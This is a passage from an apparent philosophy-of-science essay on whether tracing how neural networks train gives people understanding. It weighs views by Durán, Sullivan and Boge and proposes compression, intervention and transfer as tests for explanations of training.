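The history of the information plane shows why that condition matters. Boge and Grünke's main example of how people could overcome the opacity of learning was the two-phase account of training, which is the kind of short summary the insight view requires. They acknowledged that the account came from one kind of network but expected the approach to apply to many others, partly because mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation.

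The same property turned out to be a problem for the original result, because the layers were reversible transformations of the input and so lost no information. The summary was easy to understand, but it described the layers' behavior incorrectly.

### Reliability without transparency

Durán, Formanek and Sullivan doubt that scientists need such details. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can gain knowledge from a simulation that remains partly opaque to them, as long as it is reliable. Formanek's chapter in the 2026 volume is titled "How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love Opacity". Durán's chapter extends the 2019 paper's theory, computational reliabilism, to machine learning.

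Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output. Supporters of transparency show how the algorithm's internal workings led to the output. Under computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing the output if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm, and Durán sorts it into technical performance, scientific practice with computers, and the social processes by which researchers establish that something is reliable.

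Durán's example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. It had an AUC of 0.954, although Durán treats this figure as the share of photographs it classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

Durán thinks transparency might justify believing this network's verdict on a suspect, because someone could show how the verdict followed from the distance between the eyes or the curve of the mouth. Under computational reliabilism, the network would count as unreliable despite its high score, since good scores alone don't establish scientific value. The example is a good argument against the idea that following a computation is enough to justify its result. A perfect training record would have the same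 weakness, because it would show exactly how the network learned from the labels without showing that the labels had anything to do with faces.

But Boge and Grünke's standard of relevance includes insight as well as justification, and computational reliabilism deliberately does without insight. Durán's argument therefore gives people who only want to rely on a model a reason not to worry about tracing, but it does not settle whether tracing helps those who want to understand training. Tracing can also improve reliability without providing insight. For example, attribution scores help engineers find wrong labels, and correcting those labels may improve the next model even if nobody knows how the mistakes affected the first one.

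*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) is about understanding the world, not justification. A scientist using a climate model that computes factorials doesn't need to know whether the program calculates 5! by multiplying upwards from 1 or by working out 4! and multiplying by 5. Sullivan argues that most ignorance about neural networks is similarly harmless. In her view, the obstacle to understanding a phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

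Sullivan's main case is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of over 700,000 patients. They tested its predictions for 78 conditions, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, and found them more accurate than those of competing models. Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, admitted that they could build such models but didn't know how the models worked. Sullivan argues that knowing the exact weights, or how gradient descent produced them, wouldn't explain why a certain marker is associated with a certain disease, though medical research on the marker might.

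This seems right about disease, but Sullivan concedes that ignorance of a model's inner workings can prevent people from understanding the model itself, which is what tracing is meant to help them do. She also wants scientists to check that a model responds to real signs of disease and not to proxies, as an image classifier does if it identifies wolves by the snow behind them. Attribution could help by identifying the training images that taught the model the proxy. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan adds that people need more transparency about a model's inferences when a mistake would do more harm. A doctor should therefore want to know more about a diagnostic network than an astronomer needs to know about one that sorts galaxies.

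### Tracing how without learning what

Boge thinks Sullivan's diagnosis doesn't go far enough, because people may also not know what information a network has extracted from its data. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. Experiments have determined about 300,000 protein structures, and researchers now have predictions for more than 200 million. They still want to know why proteins fold as they do and how to design new ones. If the network has found regularities that bear on these questions, nobody can identify them from its predictions. On Boge's account, a trace of the training would show how the network learned, but not what it learned.

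Complete records and information planes fit this description well, since neither identifies the features a network uses. The network that learned addition also gives Boge's view some support. Nanda and colleagues explained both what it had learned and how it got there, but they worked out its method from the finished weights and only then followed the method's frequencies back through the checkpoints. Tracing showed them when the circuit formed but little about what it was.

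Biologists could likewise follow a folding rule through AlphaFold2's checkpoints only after someone had identified the rule. Until then, a trace could show them which proteins influenced a prediction or when the predictions improved, but they would have to look for the rule by other means.

### Three tests

Three tests can show whether a trace of training has led to the kind of informative higher-level description that Beisbart finds missing:

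- **Compression:** Is the description short enough for a person to grasp and reason with?
- **Intervention:** Does it correctly predict what would happen if someone changed the data, the loss or the settings?
- **Transfer:** Does it hold for new runs with different random seeds?

The one-sentence account of the weights u and v passes all three tests because it replaces 2,800 numbers, predicts the effect of a larger step size, and holds for any starting weights. Each test rules out accounts that pass the other two. A slogan such as "the network learns from experience" is short and true of every run, but it predicts nothing. The demon can predict the effect of any change by rerunning training, but it may have no description that a person could use. An account of one run may be short and accurate but depend on an accident of that run.

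| Trace | Compression | Intervention | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete training record | No | Only by running the changed training | No, because each run needs its own record |
| Information plane | Yes, with two numbers per layer at each moment | Poor, since measured compression continued without random batches | Fitting carries over, but compression varies |
| Data attribution | Partly, since each question has its own long list of scores | Often good for small removals in short runs, poor over long ones | Rarely for single examples, better for types of data |
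| Checkpoint studies | Yes for the small network that adds, partly for language models | Good in some cases, such as training without weight decay | Often for the general method, less often for details |

A random seed of a few digits can stand in for terabytes of saved weights, because a machine can regenerate them by rerunning the program with that seed. The first row may therefore seem unfair to records, but a person who looks at the seed learns nothing about how training will go, so this kind of compression doesn't help people understand training. Researchers may still need a record to calculate attribution scores for a particular run, or to check a proposed explanation by changing one thing and replaying the rest.

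It is less clear whether attribution gives understanding. Given a score for each of 50,000 training examples, a program can estimate how removing any 500 of them would affect one output by adding up their scores. There are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ such sets, so the scores summarize the estimated results of an enormous number of possible experiments. But they don't explain why some examples affect the output more than others. They become more informative when someone finds a pattern in them or in the retraining results, for example that a model needed worked arithmetic examples partly to learn the format of the answers. That explanation would still need its own test, such as training on examples with the right format but wrong arithmetic.

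An engineer who only wants to explain one model's mistake doesn't need an explanation that passes the transfer test. If removing ten faulty examples and replaying the training gets rid of the mistake, the engineer has learned something about its cause, even if the same examples would have done no harm in another run.

The results of checkpoint studies also depend on what people choose to explain. The small network adds by rotation across seeds, but a list of its frequencies describes only one run. Søgaard's trade-off applies here too, except that the shorter description is still true. It leaves out details that differ from run to run, which someone who wants to know how such networks learn doesn't need.

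A formula could pass all three tests and still seem to explain very little. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads appear, for example, gives no reason why they form. On the insight view, someone who knows the formula still understands something, because they can tell roughly when the heads will appear without training the model.

But the formula covers only changes to the batch size and the length of the texts. Someone who knows what the heads do can foresee that none will form if the text contains no repetition, which the formula doesn't predict. That knowledge alone wouldn't let them calculate at which update the heads will appear in ordinary text. Someone who could derive the formula from what the heads do would understand their formation better.
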